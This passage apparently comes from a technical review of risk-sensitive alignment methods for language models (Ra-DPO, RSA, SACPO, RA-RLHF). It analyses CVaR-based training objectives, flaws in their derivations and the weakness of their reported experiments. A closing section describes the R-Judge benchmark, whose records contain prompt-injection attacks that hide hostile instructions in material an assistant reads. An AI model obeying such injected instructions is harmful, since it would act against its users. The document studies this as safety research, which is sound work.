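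Leaving the KL term in can also make a low limit impossible to meet. In the example, the limit applies to the average cost plus β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). A model that always picks "water" causes no harm but has a KL divergence of 0.020. The lowest total that any model can reach is 0.013 at β = 1 and 0.002 at β = 0.1, so no model can meet a limit of 0.001, which SACPO can meet. Slater's condition, which requires some policy to be below the limit by a positive margin, is therefore a substantial assumption in RSA. Zhang and colleagues also misstate it by asking for a policy whose margin below the limit is *at most* some positive number, which any policy that breaks the limit would satisfy.

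### Which tail, and whose tokens

Zhang and colleagues use the same concave Φ for reward and cost, but being cautious about costs requires a convex measure. At q = 0.05, the lower-tail cost of "mix the bleach with" under the reference model is 0, as if the prefix were perfectly safe, while the average cost is 0.02 and the upper-tail cost is 0.4. The cautious counterpart of Φ for costs is Ψ(c) = −Φ(−c), which takes the upper tail.

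The paper's proof of the second loss uses a Bradley-Terry formula in which the response with the *higher* cost is more likely to win, which would mean that annotators prefer the more harmful response. Together with the missing minus sign, this amounts to treating c as a safety score throughout. The two errors cancel, so training raises the probability of the response that annotators marked as less harmful.

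The tail remains ambiguous, however. Suppose c is a cost and all signs are right. The second update then gives Q^c(s, z) = −β′ρ(s, z) plus a constant, where ρ is now log(π_θ/π_r). For CVaR the advantage is

−A^c(s, a) = β′ρ(s, a) + β′Ψ(log(π_r(z | s)/π_θ(z | s))),

so the risk ratio averages over the tokens that safety training has suppressed most. If c is instead a safety score, a concave Φ is the right kind, but the proof ends by moving a minus sign inside it. This is the same step as in Ra-DPO, and it switches the tail. Both readings lead to the upper tail of suppression once the errors are gone. The printed formula with the concave Φ that the paper asks for gives the lower tail, and the paper does not say which one its experiments used.

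The random quantity inside Φ is the next token, drawn from π_r, the model already trained for helpfulness, whereas the costs Q^c in the theorem assume that the original reference model continues the text. The helpfulness step has made "ammonia" more likely, so at q = 0.05 the upper-tail cost of "mix the bleach with" rises from 0.4 under the reference model to 1 under π_r, where "ammonia" accounts for the whole tail. With β′ = 0.25, this increase lowers the final model's odds of opening with "Mix" instead of "Ask" by a factor of eleven. Using π_r seems the better choice, since safety training should respond to the dangers that helpfulness training has created. However, the second step then solves a separate problem that starts from π_r, not the joint problem in the theorem.

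The risk parameter and the multiplier λ can partly substitute for each other. If the cost is 0 or 1 and the harmful token has a probability below q, upper-tail CVaR is the average cost divided by q. At q = 0.05, this makes the cost twenty times the average, which has the same effect on that one decision as multiplying λ by twenty. If RSA produces a safer model than SACPO, the difference could therefore come more from a stronger weight on cost than from any special attention to rare events.

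### What the second loss contains

For a pair of responses labelled for harmlessness, the loss is the Ra-DPO₂ loss, −log σ(u − αδ₂), with π_r replacing π_ref in both u and δ₂. It contains only probabilities from two models and the settings β, α and μ. Harm affects the loss only through the label that decides which response is y_w. No cost model scores the responses, and the loss does not include the limit d or the multiplier λ.

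The theory calls for β′ where the loss has β. Since β′ = β(1 + 1/λ), it exceeds β for every λ. The runs use settings of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01 for the second step, and Zhang and colleagues say they took their main settings from SACPO, where β is 0.1. No multiplier yields a β′ of 0.1 or less in that case. The runs most likely follow SACPO's rule, β/λ, with λ between 1 and 10. (The figure with these runs calls the numbers 1/β′. Taken literally, that would tie the model so closely to π_r that safety training could hardly change it.)

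δ₂ has a more worrying effect when the responses are labelled for harm. As in Ra-DPO₂, when a dispreferred token fills the tail, the term reduces the push against it to 1 − α times that of plain DPO. The dispreferred response is now the harmful one, and the helpfulness step has raised the probability of "ammonia" to 5.3%, enough to fill the tail at q = 0.05 once training begins to suppress it. The term therefore weakens the second step's training against the harmful behaviour that step is supposed to remove.

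RSA can still improve safety, because the harmlessness labels train the model toward harmless responses. Restraint elsewhere in the response may also keep the model coherent. But the improvement over plain Ra-DPO comes from this second set of labels, which SACPO also uses.

RSA also has a practical variant, RSA(P), which follows a variant of SACPO. It trains the second step with a large multiplier and then averages the resulting model's weights with those of π_r, so the developer doesn't need a new training run for each λ. Both papers call the mixing share q (unrelated to the q of CVaR), but they define it in opposite ways. In SACPO it is the share of the safety-trained model, and in RSA it is the share of π_r. Setting q to 0.9 therefore gives a cautious mixture in SACPO but a mostly helpfulness-trained one in RSA. Averaging weights also doesn't guarantee that the mixture's cost is below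 d, so the developer has to measure it.

### What the limit bounds

In its theory, RSA requires that

J^c(old model) + average of A^c + β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ d,

where the average runs over the new model's next tokens and J^c is the cost of a model. Zhang and colleagues never define J^c exactly. Suppose it is the nested cost of the prompt and the old model is the reference model. At the first token J^c then cancels against the same value inside the advantage, which leaves the average of Q^c under the new model, plus the drift penalty. This is a hybrid: an ordinary average over the new model's next token of a *nested* cost for everything the reference model might write afterwards.

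In the "Mix" and "Ask" example, at q = 0.05, "Mix" has a nested cost of 0.4 and "Ask" has a nested cost of 0. A model that opens with "Mix" 10% of the time therefore has an average nested cost of 0.04, before the drift penalty. If it continues like the reference model, its average cost is 0.002. On this reading, the limit is stricter than a limit on average cost.

If J^c is the ordinary average cost, no terms cancel and the limit is far too lax. The reference model recommends the poison in 1.8% of its answers, but its total is 0.018 + 0.36 − 0.4 = −0.022, which satisfies any limit of zero or above.

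Zhang and colleagues state that their algorithm keeps every successive model within its limit. Their claim relies on an inequality in which the new model's cost is at most the left-hand side above. This inequality fails for a cautious measure even if the model does not change. For an unchanged model after "mix the bleach with", the KL divergence is zero and the average advantage is 0.02 − 0.4 = −0.38, so the inequality would require the model's cost to be at least 0.38 lower than itself.

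A limit on the trained model's own tail cost would fit RSA's purpose better, but the argument from SACPO does not extend to it, because that argument relies on a mixture of two acceptable policies also being acceptable. Suppose one policy always has a cost of 0.4, and another has a cost of 1 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. Both have an upper-tail cost of 0.4 at q = 0.05, but a policy that follows each of them half of the time has an upper-tail cost of 0.52.

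An average cost equals the harm rate if every harmful answer has a cost of 1 and every other answer has a cost of 0. Preference labels don't set such a scale, because they determine costs, like rewards, only up to a constant shift for each prompt. For example, costs of 0 and 1 for two answers to a question lead to the same labels as costs of 10 and 11, though the first pair might contain a safe answer and the second two dangerous ones. Shifting a reward this way doesn't change the best policy, but a fixed cost limit d has no meaning until something else determines the shift. SACPO has the same problem when it trains on pairs.

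Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a cost difference depends on how reliably annotators agree. If 95% of them find a poisonous recipe more harmful than a safe one, the difference in cost is log 19, or about 2.9, and it is the same if 95% find an insult more harmful than a polite reply. RSA aims to suppress rare harms with a high impact, but the labels contain hardly any information about impact. The worst tail of such a cost therefore contains the answers that annotators most consistently rank as worse.

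Methods that keep an explicit cost model can at least check a limit against its scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) estimates the multiplier on a small calibration set and uses it to steer a frozen model. The multiplier corresponds to the solution of the problem with a limit on expected cost when the method ranks whole responses, but the paper describes it as a heuristic without an exact guarantee when the method steers token by token. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a requirement that, at every level of cost, the trained model exceed that level no more often than a reference model does. This covers rare, severe outcomes as well as common, mild ones, but only relative to the reference model, so if that model recommends the poison in 2% of its answers, the trained model may do so too.

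## From caution at each token to the harm rate of whole responses

A developer sets q for each token but ultimately cares about the harm rate, which is the share of whole responses that a judge marks as harmful. If harmful responses have a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0, the harm rate is the average cost. The upper-tail CVaR of the same cost is the harm rate as a risk-averse assessor would count it, called the *assessed* harm rate below. How far it exceeds the actual harm rate depends on whether the assessor applies CVaR once or at every token, and on how many unlikely tokens it takes to make a response harmful.

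### CVaR as an adversary

The dual form of CVaR defines it as the worst average outcome an adversary can produce by changing the outcomes' probabilities without multiplying any of them by more than 1/q. In the grout example at q = 0.05, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 20, so it raises "ammonia" from 2% to 40% and leaves 60% for "water". The average reward is then 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 1 = −7.4, as before. A harm with probability h has an assessed rate of h/q, or 1 if h is larger than q.

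*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this interpretation to sequences of steps. If CVaR applies once, to the total cost, the adversary may multiply the probabilities at each step by different factors, but the product of those factors along any full sequence can be at most 1/q. A nested CVaR allows a factor of up to 1/q at every token, so the product over T tokens can reach q to the power −T. At q = 0.95, the limit is about 1.05 for one token and 169 for 100 tokens. Chow and colleagues call the nested version very conservative because the worst can happen at each step.

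In the two-step grout example, "Mix" (90%) followed by "ammonia" (2%) gives a harm rate of 1.8%. With a single budget of 20 for both steps, the adversary uses a factor of 1.11 to make "Mix" certain and the remaining factor of 18 to raise "ammonia" to 36%. Under the nested measure, the adversary has a factor of 20 at each step, so it can make "Mix" certain and still raise "ammonia" to 40%.

The single budget also has a token-by-token form. Chow and colleagues use a known result that the CVaR of a total can be computed step by step if the risk level changes along the way. After "Mix" the level rises from 0.05 to 0.05 × 1.11 = 0.056, and CVaR at that level is 0.02/0.056 = 36%. So a token-by-token method need not use a nested measure. Ra-DPO's measure is nested because it keeps q the same at every token.

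### How many unlikely tokens it takes to do harm

Few responses reach the maximum factor of 169. No probability can exceed 1, so the adversary can multiply a token's probability by the full 1/q only if that probability is at most q, and it can barely raise the probability of tokens that the model was almost certain to write. A response that gains the full factor of 169 must therefore have started with a probability of at most 0.6%.

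The table shows the effect for three patterns of harm. In the first row, a single bad token makes the response harmful, and one can occur at each of 500 positions with a chance of 0.0001. The second row is the grout example. In the last row, harm requires a sequence of 20 particular tokens, each with a chance of 50%. The table gives results for both q = 0.95 and q = 0.05 because the published setting of 0.95 most likely means the worst 5%.

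| Pattern of harm | Harm rate | Once, q = 0.95 | Nested, q = 0.95 | Once, q = 0.05 | Nested, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad token at any of 500 positions | 4.877% | 5.134% | 5.127% | 97.5% | 63.2% |
| "Mix", then "ammonia" | 1.80% | 1.89% | 1.99% | 36% | 40% |
| 20 tokens in a row | 0.95 per million | 1.0 per million | 2.7 per million | 19 per million | 100% |

When one token is enough to cause harm, applying the nested measure 500 times at q = 0.95 raises the assessed harm rate from 4.9% to 5.1%. The increase is small because each harmful response contains only one unlikely token, so the adversary's factor of 1/0.95 applies about once. When harm needs 20 tokens in a row, each with a probability of at most 95%, the factor applies 20 times and the weight is 0.95 to the power −20, or about 2.8. At q = 0.05, the assessed probability of this one-in-a-million harm is 100%, because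 the token that leads towards harm fills the entire worst 5% at every step.

Nesting can also be less cautious than a single application, as the 500-position case shows. At q = 0.05, the nested adversary can raise the chance of the bad token at each position from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 500. The adversary with a single budget can make harmless continuations rarer at early positions and raise the bad token's chance by a larger factor later. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, report that managers they spoke to expected repeated risk measures to be "overly conservative", but argue that repeating a measure doesn't necessarily give a higher assessed risk than applying it once. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) likewise says only that nested CVaR can sometimes become much more conservative.

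If harmless responses get a reward of 1 and harmful ones get −5, a style of answer with 500 chances to go wrong has a value of 1 − 6 × 0.0488 = 0.707 under the mean and 0.692 under the nested measure at q = 0.95. For a trained model that can choose another style at the first token, replacing the mean with the nested measure at q = 0.95 lowers the odds of the risky style by 1.5% at β = 1 and by 14% at β = 0.1. At q = 0.05 and β = 1, it lowers them by a factor of 33.

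Real harms probably mix these patterns. A response with instructions for a weapon may depend on one early token, after which each further step is likely, while a misleading medical answer may build up from many slightly unlucky word choices. A nested measure gives far more weight to the second pattern, but there is no apparent reason to do so, since a reader suffers the same damage either way.

### Equal harm rates, different scores

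A nested measure bounds the harm rate. Let N be the assessed harm rate under the nested measure and h the real one. The adversary can leave the probabilities unchanged, so N is at least h. It can multiply a response's probability by at most q to the power −T, so h is at least N times q to the power T. A low N therefore guarantees a low harm rate, but a high N is compatible with a wide range of harm rates. With q = 0.95, T = 100 and N = 10%, the harm rate can lie anywhere between 0.06% and 10%. With q = 0.05, the lower bound is practically zero after a few tokens. The guarantee applies only to the model whose probabilities were used to compute N, and Ra-DPO computes its values from the reference model's probabilities.

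Between these limits, N can differ for models that produce exactly the same results. *RA-PbRL* gives an example with two policies that act alike for two steps and differently at the third. Both yield the same distribution of total reward, so annotators would express the same preferences about them. At a risk level of 0.2, both have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36. (The printed list of rewards gives one state two values and leaves another without any, so nobody can recompute these figures from it.)

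The same point holds in a simpler example with harm. Model 1 produces a harmful opening 1% of the time. Model 2 produces a bad first token 10% of the time, and 10% of the responses that start this way are harmful. Both models have a harm rate of 1%, and at q = 0.2, CVaR applied once gives both 5%. The nested measure also gives Model 1 5%, but it gives Model 2 50% after the bad first token and 25% at the prompt. Even if Model 1's harm rate rose to 4%, its nested score would be 20%, still lower than Model 2's.

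A risk measure is "law-invariant" if it depends only on the probabilities of the final outcomes. Nested measures in general are not law-invariant, as *RA-PbRL* notes, so no formula can turn a per-token q into a harm rate, or a harm rate into a nested score. A judge who reads only finished responses cannot measure the nested score, however many they read, because it depends on the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each step.

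This dependence on forks makes a nested objective hard to learn. *RA-PbRL* bounds its algorithm's regret, the total shortfall from the best policy during learning. For the nested objective, the bound contains a factor of 1/√p, where p is the lowest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state. If p is one in a million, that factor is 1,000. The bound for the static objective doesn't contain this factor. A lower bound shows that some such factor is unavoidable for the nested objective in certain hard cases. Nearly every long prefix of text is extremely rare, so learning a nested value accurately from samples looks hopeless in general, though DPO-style training never has to estimate that value directly.

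### What caution adds to ordinary training

The probabilities so far were for a fixed model. Preference training changes them and makes bad tokens rarer even without a risk measure. A two-step example separates this effect from that of the risk measure. Suppose the reference model picks token A or token B with equal probability. Token A leads to a reward of 0.5. After token B, the next token leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and to a harmful response with a reward of −5 with probability 0.05. Let β = 1.

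The value of B depends on the method:

- DPO uses the soft average, log(0.95 e¹ + 0.05 e⁻⁵) = 0.949.
- TDPO uses the mean, 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.7.
- Ra-DPO with CVaR at q = 0.1 uses (0.05 × (−5) + 0.05 × 1) / 0.1 = −2.

With an even reference model, the odds of B against A in the best policy are exp(value of B − 0.5). After B, all three methods have the same solution, because only one token remains and its rewards are fixed. The chance of the bad token there becomes

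0.05 e⁻⁵ / (0.95 e¹ + 0.05 e⁻⁵) = 0.013%.

| Model | Chance of B | Average reward | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.5% |
| DPO | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.0080% |
| TDPO (mean) | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.0072% |
| Ra-DPO (CVaR, q = 0.1) | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.0010% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary training, which makes the bad token 383 times rarer after B. The risk measure has no effect on that step, but it makes the model less likely to choose B, which lowers the harm rate by another factor of seven compared with TDPO. Ra-DPO₂ with α = 0.5 lies in between, with a 26% chance of B and a harm rate of 0.0034%.

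Here, Ra-DPO's extra caution lowers average reward by 0.24 compared with TDPO and prevents 62 harmful responses in a million. That is a loss of about 3,800 units of reward for each harmful response prevented, far more than the 6 units that separate a harmful response from a good one in the reward function. A developer might accept this loss if a reward of −5 badly understates the damage a harmful response does. But correcting the reward would then be more direct, and it would also make the bad token rarer after B.

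The risk measure's caution is more useful when training suppresses the bad token less thoroughly than the formula predicts. If the token's chance after B stayed at 1%, and the chances of B were as in the table, the harm rates would be 0.61% for DPO, 0.55% for TDPO and 0.08% for Ra-DPO. Ra-DPO's rate would still be about a seventh of TDPO's, but the difference would now be nearly 5,000 harmful responses in a million.

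### CVaR over whole responses

Other methods apply CVaR once, to the scores of complete responses. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier risk-aware work for considering risk only at the sentence level and ignoring that models generate text in sequence. For the harm rate, however, the whole response is the right level at which to consider risk, because a judge marks whole responses.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts RLHF in this way as RA-RLHF. At each training step, the model answers a batch of prompts and a fixed reward model scores the answers. The early updates use the full batch, and later ones use a gradually shrinking selection of the lowest-scoring answers, down to the worst share α (q in the notation used here). Because training only on failures gives the model little to learn from, the method uses this gradual schedule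 and starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive text.

RA-RLHF was tested on completing film reviews positively and on continuing toxic text harmlessly. With GPT-2 and the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −0.44 for RA-RLHF and −1.16 for ordinary RLHF, where higher is better. These scores varied a good deal over the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.37. The toxicity results varied less, with standard deviations below 0.08. On the two toxicity datasets, the non-toxicity score for the worst prompts rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83. However, RA-RLHF made the model slightly worse at predicting real reviews. A single run with the larger GPT-J gave results in the same direction.

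These are averages over the hardest *prompts*, so they show better typical behaviour on difficult inputs, but not whether rare failures on ordinary prompts became rarer. The method also emphasises difficult prompts, since the lowest scores in a mixed batch will mostly belong to hostile ones.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead take CVaR over several responses to the same prompt and then average over prompts. They attribute this objective to RA-RLHF as well, but RA-RLHF selects its worst responses from the whole batch. Suppose that 5% of prompts are hostile and lead to harm 40% of the time, while the others never do, so the overall harm rate is 2%. At q = 0.05, CVaR over all responses together is 40%. CVaR within each prompt is 100% for hostile prompts and 0% for the rest, which averages to 5%. If the same 2% were spread evenly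 over all prompts, both calculations would give 40%. Taking CVaR within prompts thus gives less weight to harm concentrated in a few prompts, where one would expect much of it to be.

Liu and colleagues' main innovation is a single model that takes the risk level as an input, so a developer can change the level after training. A small network turns the level into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, and another network predicts η, the threshold below which a response counts as part of the tail. One task in the experiments with Pythia-70M, a very small model, was to reduce harmful answers to prompts from a safety dataset. A cost model scored the answers, and the table shows the average score over the worst 20% and 80% of them (higher is safer).

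| Training | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF at q = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF at q = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| One model, level set to match | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst tenth of responses greatly improved the tail and also improved the average over the worst 80%. However, the score measures only harmlessness, so a model could become useless without losing points. On film reviews, RA-RLHF scored lower over the worst 80% of responses at q = 0.1 than at q = 0.9 (0.79 against 0.89), but runs differed by about 0.25, too much for a firm conclusion. Prompting an untrained model to be cautious worked poorly, with a score of 0.98 for the worst 20% on the safety task. To check the cost model, Liu and colleagues had a separate language model compare answers, and it rated the adjustable model about equal to models trained separately for each level.

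Both methods sample responses from the model in training, so the tail they act on shrinks as the model improves. This is the main practical difference from Ra-DPO, which computes its values as if the reference model wrote the rest of the response. In the choice between A and B, the static CVaR of the final rewards at q = 0.1, which is the average over a policy's own worst tenth of responses, is 0.4956 for the DPO policy and 0.4995 for the Ra-DPO policy. The DPO policy is almost as safe by this measure, and its average reward is 0.27 higher. However, the static approach needs a reward model and fresh responses at every step, which DPO was designed to avoid.

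The usual objection to static risk measures is that applying the same measure afresh at each stage is not time-consistent. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* describes two remedies: use a nested measure, or assess the risk once at the start and commit to the resulting plan. Commitment is often unrealistic for investors, but a language model's developer commits by training the model and does not reassess the risk level partway through a response. *RA-PbRL* also lists as a drawback that the best policy under a static measure may depend on the whole history, but this is not a problem when the state is the full text. The nested form is convenient in derivations, but time consistency is otherwise a weak reason to prefer it here.

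### Prompts, unseen harms and decoding

A per-token risk measure does not capture tail risk across prompts. Every quantity in the Ra-DPO loss concerns possible continuations of a given text, and the value of the prompt cancels between the two responses. If one prompt in a thousand leads to harm half of the time, Φ acts on the tokens after that prompt exactly as it would if the prompt were common. Only the composition of the training data can give such prompts more weight.

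No choice of q makes up for harm that annotators missed. Methods that use a learned reward model can also produce false alarms. Suppose that 0.1% of responses are harmful, and the reward model gives its lowest score both to these and to another 3% that are fine. The worst 5% then contain thirty false alarms for every harmful response, and a stricter q does not help because both have the same score. Liu and colleagues list imperfect reward and cost models among their limitations and recommend human evaluation.

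Finally, q does not determine how the finished model will choose its tokens. Developers often change the sampling temperature, which raises every token probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results. At a temperature of 1.5, the harm rates in the choice between A and B rise to 0.15% for DPO, 0.14% for TDPO and 0.04% for Ra-DPO. Ra-DPO's rate is still the lowest, but it rises 41-fold, compared with about 19-fold for the other two, because a higher temperature makes both the bad token and the risky opening that leads to it more likely. If the program always takes the most likely token instead, none of the three models ever does harm. DPO and TDPO then choose B and earn 1, while Ra-DPO chooses A and earns 0.5. If a user can write the first token of the answer and picks B, all three models have the same 0.013% chance of harm.

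## What the experiments measured

The Ra-DPO experiments measure how far a model drifts and how well it ranks preference pairs, and they include one general test of answer quality. They don't estimate a harm rate, which involves sampling many responses and having a judge mark each as harmful or harmless. The RSA experiments do assess harm, using win rates, average scores and a classification test.

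### Drift and ranking in the Ra-DPO runs

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the Ra-DPO paper, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, already fine-tuned on film reviews, on the IMDb review dataset. They also trained two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic HH, a set of about 170,000 dialogues that each end with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. The reference models came from fine-tuning Pythia on the preferred answers.

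All these runs used β = 0.1. The IMDb runs compared TDPO with Ra-DPO₁, which used CVaR at 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The HH runs compared TDPO₂ with Ra-DPO₂ at α = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Ra-DPO₂ used either the same CVaR settings or the entropic measure at μ = 5, 7 and 9, so each α had seven versions of Ra-DPO₂ and one of TDPO₂.

The published curves show sequential KL divergence and reward accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher implicit reward, so random guessing scores 50%. The paper does not say whether the pairs came from held-out data.

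Zhang and colleagues report that on IMDb, Ra-DPO₁ ranked pairs at least as well as TDPO and drifted less. Drift was considerable in these runs, where the axis for sequential KL on preferred responses goes up to 17.5. It was far smaller on HH. The HH results appear only as plots, so the table gives the labelled axis ranges from the summary plots. The results for TDPO₂ and every version of Ra-DPO₂ fall roughly within those ranges.

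| Model and risk measure | Sequential KL, preferred | Sequential KL, dispreferred | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, CVaR | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 53% to 59% |
| Pythia 1.4B, entropic | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 53% to 57% |
| Pythia 2.8B, CVaR | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 55.5% to 57.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, entropic | 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 54% to 56% |

Any gain in ranking over TDPO₂ was small. For the larger model it was at most two or three percentage points, and every method was much closer to guessing than to perfect ranking. Sequential KL adds up over positions, so a total of 0.9 on a 100-token answer averages 0.009 per token. The HH models had barely moved from their references, which left little drift for a risk measure to prevent.

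According to Zhang and colleagues, Ra-DPO₂ almost always had both higher accuracy and less drift. But they report repeated runs for only one group of settings, the 1.4B model at α = 0.5, with three random seeds per method. In those runs, they describe Ra-DPO₂ with CVaR, and with the entropic measure at μ = 5, as comparable to the baseline in accuracy, with greater stability and consistently low drift. This is the best evidence in the paper, and it supports the claim of less drift but not the claim of higher accuracy. Single runs are weak evidence when seven versions are compared with one baseline, because if all eight were equally good, one of the seven would score best seven times in eight.

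The lower drift is easier to believe, but it may occur only because Ra-DPO₂ penalizes drift more strongly than TDPO₂ at the same α. In the earlier three-token example of the risk ratio, the gradient of CVaR at q = 0.05 is about seven times as long as that of the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues observe that Ra-DPO₂ has its largest advantage at small α, and suggest that the risk ratio stays responsive because it accumulates risk step by step. A stronger penalty would produce the same pattern, since TDPO₂ does little to restrain drift when α is small. Raising α in TDPO₂ until its drift matched that of Ra-DPO₂, and then comparing their accuracy, would separate the two explanations.

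The IMDb result needs a different explanation, because Ra-DPO₁ rewards drift on the preferred response. The model may be able to get this reward with very little KL divergence. Suppose training makes a token with a reference probability of 1% about 150 times rarer and spreads the freed probability over the others. The KL divergence at that position is then 0.04, while the upper-tail CVaR at q = 0.01 is 5. A few such changes can make the loss on a pair small, after which its gradient shrinks and the probabilities of the remaining tokens stay the same. If this happened, a low sequential KL would not reveal the kind of drift that the method is meant to control. Plots of the sequential risk ratio would show whether it did, but the paper has none.

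### Why neither curve is a harm rate

A model can rank responses correctly and still sometimes write the bad ones. Suppose training lowers the chance of "ammonia" after "mix the bleach with" from 2% to 1.9%. The log-probability ratio is now positive for "water" and negative for "ammonia", so the pair counts as correctly ranked, but the model still recommends ammonia in 19,000 of every million such answers.

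Sequential KL can even rise when a model becomes safer. Cutting the chance of "ammonia" to 0.02% would prevent 99% of the poisonous answers but add 0.07 to the sequential KL. The plot captions describe lower values as better, so this improvement would count as a worse result.

Sequential KL is also close to what the loss penalises on dispreferred responses, so a low value there shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the restraint is useful. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the restraint served its purpose of preserving the models' reasoning. They also did not report how positive the generated film reviews were or give separate results for the harmlessness dialogues in HH.

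Zhang and colleagues write that Ra-DPO "may not be fully effective" against harmful content and toxicity. For these problems, they recommend building risk measures into Safe RLHF or SACPO, and they later did this with RSA.

### The AlpacaEval result

The Ra-DPO paper tests generated text only with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to general instructions with an opponent's. Zhang and colleagues used models trained on HH and sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The baselines here also include KTO, whose loss function is based on the psychology of gains and losses, and an offline form of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The paper reports margins of 1.6 to 1.9 points for the plain win rates and 0.4 to 0.6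 points for the length-controlled ones.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO₂ | 55.7 | 52.1 |
| Ra-DPO₁ | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| TDPO₁ | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| TDPO₂ | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| PPO (offline) | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| KTO | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 44.7 | 51.1 |

The paper is unclear about which model was the opponent. The caption and the discussion of the results identify it as a preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023, but the description of the set-up says that the win rates are "evaluated based on" oasst-pythia-12b, an open assistant model with 12 billion parameters. These statements are consistent if GPT-4 was the opponent and the Pythia assistant was the judge. A weak judge choosing almost at random would also explain why seven ways of training a small Pythia model all score just above 50% against GPT-4, a result that a competent judge would be unlikely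 to produce. If the Pythia assistant was instead the opponent, both the caption and the discussion are wrong. Under either reading, the figures do not show that the small Pythia model writes better answers than GPT-4.

The plain win rates do not clearly separate the methods. They span 2.4 points, and the stated margin of about 1.8 points matches the standard error expected for AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. After length control, Ra-DPO₁ leads TDPO₁ by 0.9 points, little more than one standard error of the difference. Ra-DPO₂ leads TDPO₂ by 3.5 points, or about five standard errors. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a lead that large, but the margins do not cover variation between training runs. The lead also comes entirely from the length correction, since Ra-DPO₂ is 0.1 points behind on the plain win rate. If the judge was as weak as it seems, even a stable preference would be little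 evidence of quality.

### How the RSA experiments tested for harm

For RSA, Zhang and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter copy of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model that gives both benign and harmful answers. They trained it on the paired helpfulness and harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, making three passes over the data in each of the two steps. To save memory, they used 4-bit weights and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They trained DPO, Ra-DPO and SACPO with nearly identical settings, and took three Safe RLHF models from that project's public release.

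The evaluation copies the one Wachi and colleagues used for SACPO, with 129 harmless prompts to test helpfulness and 83 hostile prompts to test safety. They separated the two sets because a judge rating helpfulness on hostile prompts scored safe models as more helpful than people did. They used GPT-4 as the judge, whereas Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, so win rates from the two papers are not comparable.

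The RSA paper's main chart shows how often each model's answers beat those of the original Alpaca copy. Zhang and colleagues report that RSA reached better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than Safe RLHF, SACPO and Ra-DPO. With 83 prompts, however, a win rate of 80% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. A harmful answer can also win if the original model's answer is worse, for example when the original model gives a complete recipe for poison and the trained model gives half of one.

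In one printed example, the prompt asked for a sentence that subtly belittles someone's intelligence. RSA(P), the variant that averages the weights of two models, wrote one and then explained why it could hurt, while the two-step SACPO model declined. In several other examples, the averaged SACPO model ran on into hashtags or repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit, while the RSA models finished normally. These few examples suggest that the risk term may help with coherence, as one would expect from a restraint on drift. A judge that is supposed to compare responses on harm could easily favor the more coherent one.

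Zhang and colleagues also give harmlessness scores by category of hostile prompt, such as crime, insults and privacy. They say that RSA's average scores are competitive in every category and vary less than the baselines', and they conclude that RSA suppresses rare but severe harms. The sample of 83 prompts is far too small to support that conclusion. The examples cover eight categories, so there are about ten prompts per category. Even a model that gave no harmful answers to all 83 could have a harm rate of up to 3.5% on prompts of this kind, at 95% confidence. The paper reports neither a harm rate nor a tail measure of cost such as CVaR.

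### A test of recognising harm

The RSA paper's only table of numerical results comes from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model classifies records of interactions as safe or unsafe. The base model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the records contained injection attacks, which hide hostile instructions in material that an assistant reads. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model flags, and specificity is the share of safe records that it does not flag. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged records that are unsafe.

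The published percentages fit a set of 200 unsafe and 214 safe records, so we can calculate what a program would score if it called every record unsafe.

| Method | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Average of recall and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0 | 39.7 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| Ra-DPO, entropic | 71.5 | 34.1 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 72.5 | 36.5 | 60.3 | 54.5 |
| SACPO | 83.0 | 22.9 | 62.5 | 53.0 |
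| RSA, entropic | 91.0 | 30.8 | 68.7 | 60.9 |
| RSA, CVaR | 81.0 | 49.1 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Calling everything unsafe | 100 | 0 | 65.1 | 50.0 |

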